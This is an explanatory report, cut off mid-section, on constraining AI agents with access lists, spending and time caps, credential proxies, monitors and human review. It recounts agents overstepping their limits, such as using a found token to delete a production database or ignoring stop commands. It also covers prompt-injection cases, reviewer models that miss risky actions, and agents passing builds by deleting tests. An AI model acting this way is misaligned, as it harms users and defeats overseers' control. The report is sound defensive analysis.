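# Limiting AI agents instead of trusting them: access lists, spending and time limits, independent records, withheld credentials and reviewed changes

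## What an agent can do, and what it means to rely on it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. It can read files, run commands, query databases and change records, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. An organisation relies on an agent wherever a good outcome depends on the agent choosing well. The organisation can make that reliance safer by training and testing the agent until its choices deserve confidence. It can also make less depend on those choices by deciding in advance what the agent can reach and how much it can spend, and using ordinary software to enforce those limits. This second approach uses ideas from computer security that are decades older than language models.

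For example, a company keeps its software in 60 repositories, each a store of code with its history of changes. Every night a build server compiles the projects and runs their tests, and sometimes a build fails. In one of the repositories, the company leaves the routine job of fixing failed builds to an agent. Each run may cost at most $20, last at most 90 minutes and open at most three pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when someone authorized to merge them does so.

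The agent needs fairly little for this. It has to read the code in that one repository and the log of the failed build, then edit a copy of the code and run the tests on it. This takes a machine and a way to download the outside packages the project uses. The agent also has to reach the service that runs the model, push its work to a separate branch, and open a pull request. It doesn't need the other 59 repositories, the production database, the keys that publish releases, or the right to merge.

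### From a request to an effect

The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that passes the model's requests to tools and can refuse them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model returns an answer without requesting a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

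The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, describes a run similar to the nightly repair. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the code and the test file, edits the code and requests a second test run, which passes. It ends with a sentence reporting the fix. Control does not return to the program that started the run between the first turn and the last.

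Suppose the build-repair agent is ready to open a pull request. The model produces a short structured text containing the name of a tool and its inputs, here the repository, the branch and a title. The harness checks this text against any rules the company has set, then either refuses it or runs the tool. The tool sends a request to the code-hosting service with a credential, which is a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof that the holder may act. The service checks that the credential is valid and covers pull requests in this repository. If so, it creates the pull request and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the prompt. Until the service creates the pull request, nothing outside has changed, and the company has had two places to stop the request, in the harness and in the permissions attached to the credential.

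The service that receives an agent's request has no information about the task. It receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, and would treat the same request from a person or a nightly script no differently. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in their research survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The person who asked for the work, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that acts can be four separate parties. A valid credential shows only that the request comes from an accepted holder, not that anyone delegated this particular action. Surapani and colleagues want delegation checked at every tool call.

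The company is therefore concerned with the agent's effective authority, which is every operation on every resource that the agent can cause, directly or through a tool or credential it can reach. This authority is often broader than the list of tools suggests. For example, a tool that runs shell commands can start other programs, and those programs may find credentials on the machine. A restriction on one tool also does not carry over to others. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, a confined environment for running commands, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

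### Harm that no user intended

An agent can do damage that its user did not intend. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, attributes such damage to causes including honest mistakes, prompt injection, "overeager" behaviour and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic said it was not seeing the last of these in practice at the time.

An agent makes a plain mistake when it misreads the situation. In September 2026 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. Some of the folders in it were junctions, which point to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's repository so badly that the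 developer lost the file history. The SC Media UK article is based on TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which names Claude Code as the agent but uses the word "allegedly", so the details should be treated with some caution. Careless deletion scripts have long followed links in the same way.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it to do something its user did not ask for. It is possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same prompt. Codex labels the items in a prompt with roles, which Bolin describes as indicating how much weight the content should have. A developer's message, for example, ranks above a user's. But the model does this weighing itself, and no separate program stops it from treating a sentence in a build log as an instruction.

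Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* gives an invented example. Cloudflare, which sells controls of this kind, published the design. In the example, a finance agent compares ledgers every night, and an outsider has added an instruction to one ledger memo to send the full account history to the payment processor as a support case. If the agent complies, it sends the data through a channel the company had approved for other purposes. The build-repair agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including comments in the packages it downloads and messages those packages print during a test.

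Overreach is an action outside the agent's assigned task, often one that looks like a way to finish that task. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a private area for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent searched unrelated files, found a token with far wider access and used it.

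*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) presents the explanation given by Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, whereas its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same step. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the programming interface. Railway has an interest in who gets blamed, but its explanation of how the deletion happened is more believable because it admits a gap in its own product.

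Anthropic's internal incident log contains smaller cases of the same kind. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another, asked to clean up old branches, deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones. It is hard to say how common such incidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data-security products, and the rate can't be calculated without knowing the total number of runs.

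The causes call for different repairs to the model, but they look much alike from outside because in each case a system receives a technically valid request. A limit on what the agent can reach therefore works without anyone having to identify the cause. If the agent has no means to delete data, neither a misread link nor a planted sentence can lead it to do so.

### Why an instruction cannot enforce a limit

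The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent what not to do. Summer Yue, whom Tom's Hardware identifies as Meta's AI alignment director, tried this in February 2026 with an agent called OpenClaw. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer.

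Anthropic gives the same warning about compaction in its own product and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reinserts with every request. This prevents the rules from being lost, but each rule is still one piece of text among many, and the model's next output depends on all of them, including any that an outsider has planted.

A limit in the harness works differently from one in the prompt. If the company writes "open at most three pull requests" in the prompt, a fourth request becomes less likely. If it puts the limit in the harness, the harness counts each successful use of the tool and refuses further requests after three, whatever the prompt contains and whatever reasons the model gives. As Silverlock puts it, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code's permission rules,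 which says that instructions shape what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows, because the program enforces the rules.

Rules in software have gaps too. Anthropic cautions that a rule against a particular shell command catches the form the model usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program itself. Similarly, if the agent can also reach the code-hosting service from the shell, the harness's counter misses any pull requests the agent opens that way. Such gaps are a reason to add a second check outside the harness, in the network or at the receiving service.

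Limits are still worth stating in the agent's prompt. The agent can then plan for three pull requests, where it might otherwise spend part of its $20 budget on attempts that the harness rejects.

### Four older ideas

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason, which applies well to agents, was that this limits the damage from accident or error. They also wanted the system to check every access to every object, and observed that a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one. Least privilege still comes first in much of the advice on agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion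 to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. A company may review its employees' access every quarter, as Silverlock points out, but an agent that exists for minutes needs its access fitted to each task.

In 1988, Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that takes authority it was given for one purpose and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Many more people could misuse an AI agent this way, since any text it reads may work as a request.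 Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which untrusted content causes the agent to use the user's authority.

Separation of duties, a practice older than computers, protects a business's books by dividing a transaction among several people. One person authorises a purchase, another records the arrival of the goods, and a third authorises payment, so a false entry requires several people to collude or make matching errors. David Clark and David Wilson brought the practice into computer security in 1987, when they compared commercial practice with military rules about secrecy. For an agent, the equivalent is a second key, which is an approval or credential that an action requires and that another person or system holds, such as the right to merge a pull request.

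The most recent idea came from Google. In *BeyondCorp* (2014), Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer explained why the company had stopped trusting its internal network. Access depended on the user and the device, not on whether the request came from inside the building. Silverlock extends the argument to agents: permission for one action should not carry over to the next merely because both belong to the same run.

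Surapani and colleagues grant that none of these principles is new. But the principles now apply to a new kind of planner, whose choice of action varies and can depend on text from people the company has never dealt with.

### Five controls, and why the list comes first

Five controls put these ideas to work:

1. The organisation lists what the agent can reach and refuses it everything else.
2. It caps the money, actions and time that a run can use.
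3. It records the agent's actions at points outside the agent, so that the record does not rest on the agent's own account.
4. It keeps credentials out of the agent's hands, for instance by letting a proxy, a program between the agent and other systems, attach them to permitted requests.
5. It passes the agent's changes through a review that someone else completes.

The access list comes first because an organisation cannot cap, watch or withhold what it has not listed. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a token from a file unrelated to its task. A company that doesn't know such a token exists can neither remove it nor set an alarm on its use, and a spending cap would have done little to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. Review comes last because it covers what the agent produces within the other limits. It also depends on those limits, because an agent that finds a credential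 with permission to merge changes can merge them without the reviewer's approval.

Even with all five controls in place, the company still relies on the agent to do the work properly. An agent can spend less than $20, change only one repository and submit a single pull request that makes the build pass by deleting the failing test. This breaks none of the limits, so the outcome depends on whether the reviewer notices the deletion.

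## Four views on how far limits can replace trust

Suppose the build-repair agent traces a failed build to a bug in a shared library, in one of the 59 repositories outside its task. A two-line change there would fix the build. The company could refuse the agent access, have a second program judge the request on the spot, ask an engineer, or let the agent go ahead because its repairs have been sound for three months. Each answer has advocates, and almost all of them accept some limits and some trust. They disagree about which to rely on more.

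### Shrinking what the agent can do

Silverlock's Agent Access Model makes the fullest case for refusing to trust agents. It proposes giving an agent less authority, "so there is less to judge in the first place", whereas much current work tries to improve each decision about access. For a nightly repair, for example, someone who understands the job writes a template listing what the agent may touch, and every run starts from that template. The company then needs one policy for each kind of task, however many runs it starts.

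The template alone does not settle what a run may do. When a run starts, the access system keeps only the operations that appear in three sets at once: the template, the rights of the person for whom the agent acts, and the rights of the agent service. It then applies the rules of whoever owns the resource. The result is the run's ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ person's rights ∩ service's rights, less anything the resource owner forbids

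The run can access only the one repository named in its template and can't merge changes, even though the engineer responsible for repairs might have the right to merge in a dozen repositories and the agent service might be able to read all 60. If the engineer loses access to that repository, the next run loses it too. Limiting the run this way also guards against Hardy's confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to misuse its authority on someone else's behalf.

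The agent's maximum access never increases during a run. If it finds a bug in a shared library that its task doesn't cover, it can report the bug, but fixing it requires a new task with a template that covers the library.

Silverlock bases the model on five principles. Credentials expire with the task and work only alongside a key that the harness keeps, so a stolen token is useless alone. The harness and the network enforce the limits, never the prompt. People approve only the decisions worth their attention. The company revises its templates based on what earlier runs used. During a run, the agent can lose abilities but not gain them, a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. For example, the agent loses its outside connections when it reads protected data.

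Revising templates from evidence is difficult. A permission that many successful runs never used may still be needed for a rare recovery step. Repeated refusals of a request may suggest that it should be granted, but an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it seems routine. In Silverlock's design, the software therefore only proposes changes, and a policy owner decides whether to apply them to later runs.

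A company can read and test a ceiling like this before any agent runs. In Silverlock's finance example, the planted instruction fails whatever the model decides, because the run has already lost the channel the instruction needs. The example is invented, so it explains the design but is not evidence of how well the design works. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the design.

Silverlock concedes that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over. An agent that serves a whole team poses a harder problem. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, the agent can leak them by drawing on a summary it wrote for Alice when it answers Bob's question. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end.

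GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security of its Agentic Workflows, makes a more pessimistic assumption, that an agent will try to read and write what it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it legitimately has. The agent can read the repository but can only queue its changes. After it exits, ordinary programs check the queue. They drop kinds of change that the workflow's author did not allow, enforce limits on the number of changes, and remove secrets and unwanted links. GitHub gives the example of a limit of three pull requests per run, the same as the build-repair agent's.

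GitHub sells the service it describes, but it acknowledges that each restriction makes some legitimate work harder, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the machine they run on. It also accepts that an agent with no access to secrets, and with every change checked, can still use its tools in unintended ways.

Support for giving agents only the permissions they need extends well beyond the companies that sell such limits. Bengio and colleagues call this principle, known as least privilege, "one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus" in managing the risks of agents. They cite Singapore's media and cybersecurity authorities, the US standards institute NIST, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. None of this is enforceable regulation yet. Bengio and colleagues also want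 an agent's permissions to change with its task instead of staying fixed from the start, with explicit authorisation for any increase.

That agreement covers a limited problem, since the principles address agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. Bengio and colleagues leave aside agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal effectively.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, objects that least privilege is assessed one identity at a time, while agents combine their permissions. Suppose the build-repair agent can write to a branch, and a second agent reads new branches and prepares releases. Neither list of permissions looks alarming, but together they could allow text in a build log to affect a published release.

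Parisel measures how far such a route could reach. The company's resources form a tree, and the distance between two of them is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both. With the whole company at depth 0 and its departments at depth 1, two repositories in Engineering are 1/8 apart, while a repository and a Finance ledger are 1/2 apart. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In either case, the greatest distance between the relevant permissions must also reach a threshold that the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy then includes whatever the agents along those arrows are allowed to do.

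This method is for screening designs, and Parisel does not claim that every arrow marks a usable route. It supplements least privilege. But it means that a company can set sensible limits for each agent and still misjudge what the agents can do together.

### Judging each action at machine speed

The opposing worry is that nobody can set the right limits in advance. Valente and Zalewski (2026) write in *Beyond Zero* that tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second strain Google's older access systems. They also point out that an agent often receives all of its user's permissions, which are usually too broad already. A person's work changes from week to week, and a fixed list cannot keep up. A system with information about everyone's current work could grant less access by default and widen it when the work required it.

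Beyond Zero therefore makes a decision for each action on each resource. AI first uses staff records, project records and past activity to work out who each person or agent is, how sensitive each document is, and what everyone's current work requires. Most of this has to be done beforehand, because lengthy reasoning would delay each request too much. The system also collects access logs, device signals, and agents' prompts, plans and tool calls.

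A reasoning engine allows, denies or challenges each request. A quick check applies rules to the prepared facts. A slower one looks for patterns, such as a user opening 500% more files than colleagues in similar jobs. To pass a challenge, the user might have to give a reason, touch a security key or get the document owner's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can cut off some or all of the user's access.

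Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an agent that is allowed to read sales reports but requests a highly confidential planning document. Under BeyondCorp, Google's earlier model, the user, the agent and the machine all pass the check, and the request succeeds. Under Beyond Zero, the engine finds that the user handles financial-services accounts in one region and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. A policy requires a relevant work assignment for documents of this class, and the user has none. The user must confirm that the request was intended and then ask the team that owns the document for approval. The user fails these challenges, and the system restricts the user's access.

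AI supplies the facts here, such as how sensitive the document is and what the user works on, and a fixed rule then determines access. That partly answers a complaint in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, which quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News: "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Valente and Zalewski likewise keep a base of fixed policies because a wholly dynamic system is hard to verify. But a fixed rule still gives the wrong answer if the AI has mislabelled the document. Valente and Zalewski also foresee the engine relaxing some controls when the risk seems low, and a model error can then let through something that a fixed control would have stopped.

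There is little evidence from actual use. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, report that early internal deployments at Google improve the detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. They are Google executives, and Google sells security products. InfoQ quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who supports the goals but calls the paper "aspirational" and warns ordinary companies against trying to copy Google.

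Coding agents already use a smaller version of this idea. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside the project go ahead and sends riskier actions to a second model for review. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent may try a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

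The reviewer let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. A template avoids this problem by recording consent beforehand, but only for the actions its author thought of.

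### Keeping a person at the decisive step

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to prevent agents from "autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions count as high impact.

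The agencies' main reason is that an error in such a case is damaging and hard to reverse. They advise organisations to assume for now that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. The agencies sell no agents or controls, but they are held responsible for security failures and not for work delayed by waiting for approval, so their caution is to be expected.

A small case from August 2026 illustrates their point. The Australian Signals Directorate, citing ABC News, described an agent that was booking gym classes for its user. It changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. That customer had no part in setting the agent's limits, but a person reviewing the step could at least have objected on the customer's behalf.

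The second argument concerns responsibility. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote in June 2026, "Human oversight maintains accountability for outcomes". Its *Agentic AI addendum* asks public bodies to assign human accountability for what an agent does, keep records linking that accountability to the agent's actions, and have a person approve or supervise the work. Someone affected by a decision can then question a person who had the power to stop it.

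European law supports part of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which probably don't include an agent that repairs builds. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that agents performing irreversible actions need confirmation prompts, a way to undo actions where feasible, and boundaries that the organisation can adjust. To limit the delay that approval causes, it says the software should hold only the steps that depend on the disputed action, let the others continue, and check conditions again before resuming. For instance, the build-repair agent could keep fixing an unrelated test while an engineer considers the change to the shared library.

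The law firm Baker McKenzie finds in *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) that US law generally holds the people and companies behind an agent responsible. It also reports that a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. This gives a company good reason to control its agents, but it does not show that a person must approve each important action, because the company remains responsible whether or not an employee approved it.

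Approving an agent's proposal also does not transfer responsibility to the employee who approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approved the freezing of customers' accounts. The book argues that the organisation is still responsible for the frozen accounts under European and Indian data-protection law. It calls the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a borrowed term for a person who takes the blame for a failure without the information or authority to prevent it. It would instead correct the reasoning that led the agent to propose the freezes, because the error arose there. No court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation and its reviewer, so this remains an argument about how the law should apply.

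*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI that was always correct offered people either six possible responses to a dangerous situation or only four, two or one, with the rest blocked as unsafe. Narrowing the choice helps the reviewer and can make the outcome safer, but a person left with one option hardly exercises the judgement they were included for.

The case for human approval is therefore strongest when the reviewer has time, relevant knowledge and a real power to refuse. An engineer who maintains the shared library and reads a two-line change has all three, but someone who receives 300 proposals a day probably doesn't.

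### Widening freedom with the agent's record

Some researchers want people to supervise an agent less as it proves reliable, as an organisation does with a good employee. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) holds that people come to trust an agent through consistent, observable performance and can gradually intervene less. It adds that machines don't tire and may do repetitive work more dependably than people. On this view, permanent limits waste much of what a reliable agent could do. Bengio and colleagues similarly write of human oversight that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default".

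Anthropic goes further in one respect, concluding in a February 2026 study that "the latitude granted to models in practice lags behind what they can handle" (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The study found that experienced users of Claude Code were more likely than new users to let it run without approving each action. Anthropic calls this "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may simply have changed settings they disliked. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. Anthropic benefits when customers hand over more work, and its study measures how much people trust the agent, not whether the agent deserves that trust.

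*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes making trust in agents more deliberate by treating autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An organisation can therefore choose to have even a very capable agent work under an approver.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets a separate trust level for each of an agent's skills rather than one for the whole agent. At the lowest level, the agent only drafts an action. At the second, a person approves each draft, and at the third, a person checks a sample of completed actions. At the highest, the agent acts freely and the company audits it afterwards. A sales agent could therefore assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. No agent may edit its own trust level, but the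 paper does not specify how good or bad results should change it.

In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent starts by only observing. Once it begins work, it moves up a level in a given skill when it has shown competence and a person has recorded an authorisation. If quality drops, the system moves it down automatically. Automatic demotion makes sense because an unnecessary demotion wastes some time, while a late one can do harm.

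*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a case close to the build-repair agent. A software team lets an agent install small updates to outside packages by itself because the team considers the tests and a vulnerability scanner sufficient checks. Any change to the login code needs a plan that a person has approved. After a quarter without incident, the team loosens its rules for package updates but keeps the strict rules for the login code, where two changes had raised serious questions.

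Three months of clean nightly runs is limited evidence that an agent can be trusted. If each run has the same independent chance of a serious error, 90 clean runs rule out only error rates above about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The agent could still average about one serious error a month. The record also depends on what the checks can detect. If a build-repair agent deletes failing tests, the builds pass and its record improves.

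An agent's record can also become less reliable over time. A new version of the model may behave differently from the one that built the record, and a planted instruction can create a situation that did not arise in any earlier run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should stay "justified by current evidence", and notes that the problem is worse for agents that learn while in use. The six cybersecurity agencies add that models may act differently when someone is evaluating them. A long record therefore justifies more freedom in reversible work with good checks than in rare, destructive actions, for which there may be no record.

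### Where the views combine

Most of these authors combine approaches. Silverlock reserves human approval for high-risk actions within the ceiling and for changes to the templates, and writes that the Agent Access Model and Beyond Zero "fit together" because a small ceiling leaves the reasoning engine fewer actions to judge. GitHub combines narrow access with human review. Its agents have read-only access by default and submit changes through pull requests or comments that people can inspect, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Agentic Workflows* (2026). *The Digital Apprentice* lets an agent earn freedom, but a person decides each promotion. The guidance from the six agencies includes all four approaches: least privilege, a second agent to check new tasks, human approval for high-impact actions, and autonomy that grows in stages.

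The company could similarly limit the build-repair agent to one repository, have an automatic reviewer watch for odd behaviour within that limit, and leave merging to an engineer. After a good year, it might let the simplest package updates merge automatically.

The combination still requires choosing which control prevails. When SalesGenie's user asks for a document outside the usual work, the team that owns the document can approve the request. In Silverlock's model, nobody can widen the limits of a run in progress, so the work must start again as a new task. For the shared library, Beyond Zero might let the owner grant access within minutes. Silverlock would accept the delay of a new task so that neither anything the agent has read nor a hurried approver can widen the limits.

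### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement concerns facts that a company can investigate. The case for small authority depends on someone being able to list everything an agent can reach, including forgotten tokens like the one that gave access to the PocketOS database. If the list is incomplete, the agent can do more than its written limits suggest. Limits on money, actions and time apply even to unlisted access, but a company would still need to find out whether they prevent serious damage or only long, expensive failures.

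Beyond Zero and earned autonomy both rely on conclusions drawn from an agent's past behaviour, so they need records that the agent cannot distort and that are detailed enough to tell good work from bad. Withholding credentials is of little use if the agent can't do its job without them.

The argument for human review depends on whether people can read changes as fast as agents produce them and notice what matters. To approve single actions, an organisation should choose whichever of a person, a model or a fixed rule makes the fewest serious errors on the same requests, at a cost it can afford.

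The hardest question is whether the limits hold against very capable agents. The software that enforces them has flaws, and an agent that is good at finding flaws might find those too. The more likely that is, the more the company depends on the agent not trying to find them, and the stronger the case for working on the agent's trustworthiness as well as on the limits.

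## Can everything an agent can reach be listed?

Before the company can confine the build-repair agent to one repository, it has to know what else the agent could touch. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as a set of pairs, each an operation and a resource, such as "read the build log" or "merge into the payments repository". The set includes what the agent can do indirectly, so it can be much larger than anyone meant to grant.

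The company can work out the set in rounds. It first writes down what the agent reaches directly: its tools, the credentials on its machine, the network destinations open to it, any storage it shares with other programs, and any agents that read its output. It then asks what each of these reaches in turn. A credential opens whatever its issuer allows. A file that another program runs gives the agent some of that program's permissions. If E₀ is the direct set and reach(E) is everything that the pairs in E open up, each round computes

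Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ ∪ reach(Eₖ)

and the company stops when a round adds nothing new. It then marks the pairs the task needs, removes as many of the others as it can, and sets the harness and the network to refuse anything unmarked. With refusal as the default, forgetting something the agent needs makes a run fail, and somebody notices. If the company listed only what is forbidden, a forgotten item would leave access open and nobody would notice.

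### One token, 60 repositories

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. It connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. If the user signs in with an older type of access token that carries the broad "repo" permission, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and it can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools in that repository.

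For a user with access to all 60 of the company's repositories, that makes up to 2,400 combinations of tool and repository, 960 of which can change something. The task needs only two, and the extra access is dangerous in practice. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the security company Invariant Labs in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

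A newer kind of token, limited to reading the one repository, would have prevented this. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. The broad token is tempting because it covers all of these. It is easier to choose narrow permissions for the nightly repair, since it is the same job every night.

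A narrow token still leaves much to specify. Surapani and colleagues want least privilege set at five levels: which tools the agent has, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what inputs the agent may supply, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. Software for building agents often covers only the first. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports a 2026 audit of several frameworks that restricted the choice of tools but by default did not authorise each call. In such a framework, an entry that reads "may open pull requests" covers every repository where the token is valid, unless the company adds a check on the repository's name.

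### The list for the build-repair agent

The table applies the procedure to the nightly repair. The second column, "Where that leads", is the one that people tend to leave out.

| What the agent reaches | Where that leads | What the company allows | What it removes or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository | A push starts the build server | Reading code, pushing to repair branches, opening three pull requests | Merging, settings, build instructions, the other 59 repositories |
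| The build server | It runs the agent's code with its own token and secrets | Reading the failed log, running tests | Write access and all secrets for repair branches |
| The test machine | Any login or cloud service available from it | Running commands on a copy of the code | Saved logins; the machine itself after each run |
| The package mirror | The public registries it copies from | Downloading packages | Uploads and all other internet addresses |
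| The model service | An outside provider receives the code in the prompts | Sending prompts, receiving replies | The provider's other services |
| The shared build cache | Other projects' builds use its contents | Reading | Writing |
| An agent that prepares releases | It reads new branches | Nothing | Its access to repair branches |

The build server is the easiest of these to overlook. The agent has no permission to publish a release, but each push makes the server run the code in the agent's branch, and the server may hold its own credentials. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows, the files that tell GitHub's build service what to run. About 62% of them started on a push. When a workflow used secrets, the service wrote them to files that every step of the same job could read, even steps that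 didn't need them. GitHub told the researchers that it planned to restrict this. An agent that can push code effectively has whatever access the build server gives that code, until the company restricts it.

The shell is also awkward, because it can run any program on the machine, whereas a tool that opens pull requests performs one operation. The coding harness in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has to recognise common commands for reading and searching files to distinguish them from commands that do more. The company can depend less on recognising commands if the machine starts empty and its network reaches only the listed destinations, because an unexpected command then has little to act on.

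The same harness also fixes the ceiling for the whole task before the model sees any text from the repository or output from a tool, so text that an outsider has planted in the code can't influence the list. Sub-agents draw their authority from the same ceiling.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent can leak the company's code even if every entry on its list looks harmless, because the entries may be dangerous in combination. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. An attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. In the Invariant Labs case, the token permitted every call the agent made.

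Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, applies the same idea as a limit. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also proposes banning particular combinations of permissions, in addition to capping the permissions of each role.

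Parkinson and colleagues make the rule precise enough for a program to enforce. They label each kind of access U for untrusted input, S for sensitive data or X for an outward channel. If Π is the set of labels a session has collected so far and p(x) the labels on a newly requested access x, the system refuses x whenever

{U, S, X} ⊆ Π ∪ p(x)

A session keeps its labels after access ends, because text that the model has read stays in its context. In a simulation with made-up settings, an agent summarising issues in a public repository reads a planted instruction and starts reading its user's private code. The system refuses its request to open a pull request in the public repository, and refuses again after the agent's access to the private code has expired. The rule keeps the code from leaving but doesn't stop the agent from collecting it, and by the second refusal the agent has read eight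 private repositories.

A strict reading of the rule would also stop the nightly repair, because the agent reads logs and packages that contain strangers' text, works in a private repository, and pushes code. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, only writing to a public repository counts as an outward channel, so pushing a branch that only employees can see would be acceptable. But the rule also covers actions that change something, and pushing a branch does. The company has to decide how to label the push, and a wrong label defeats the check. Parkinson and colleagues include correct labelling among the assumptions behind their guarantees.

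Package downloads are a clearer case, since a connection that brings data in can also carry data out. The table therefore permits only the company's own mirror, although a flaw in the mirror could open a route to the internet. The company can't close the outward connection to the model service, so it has to either trust the provider with the code or run a model on its own machines.

### Closing the channel before the data arrives

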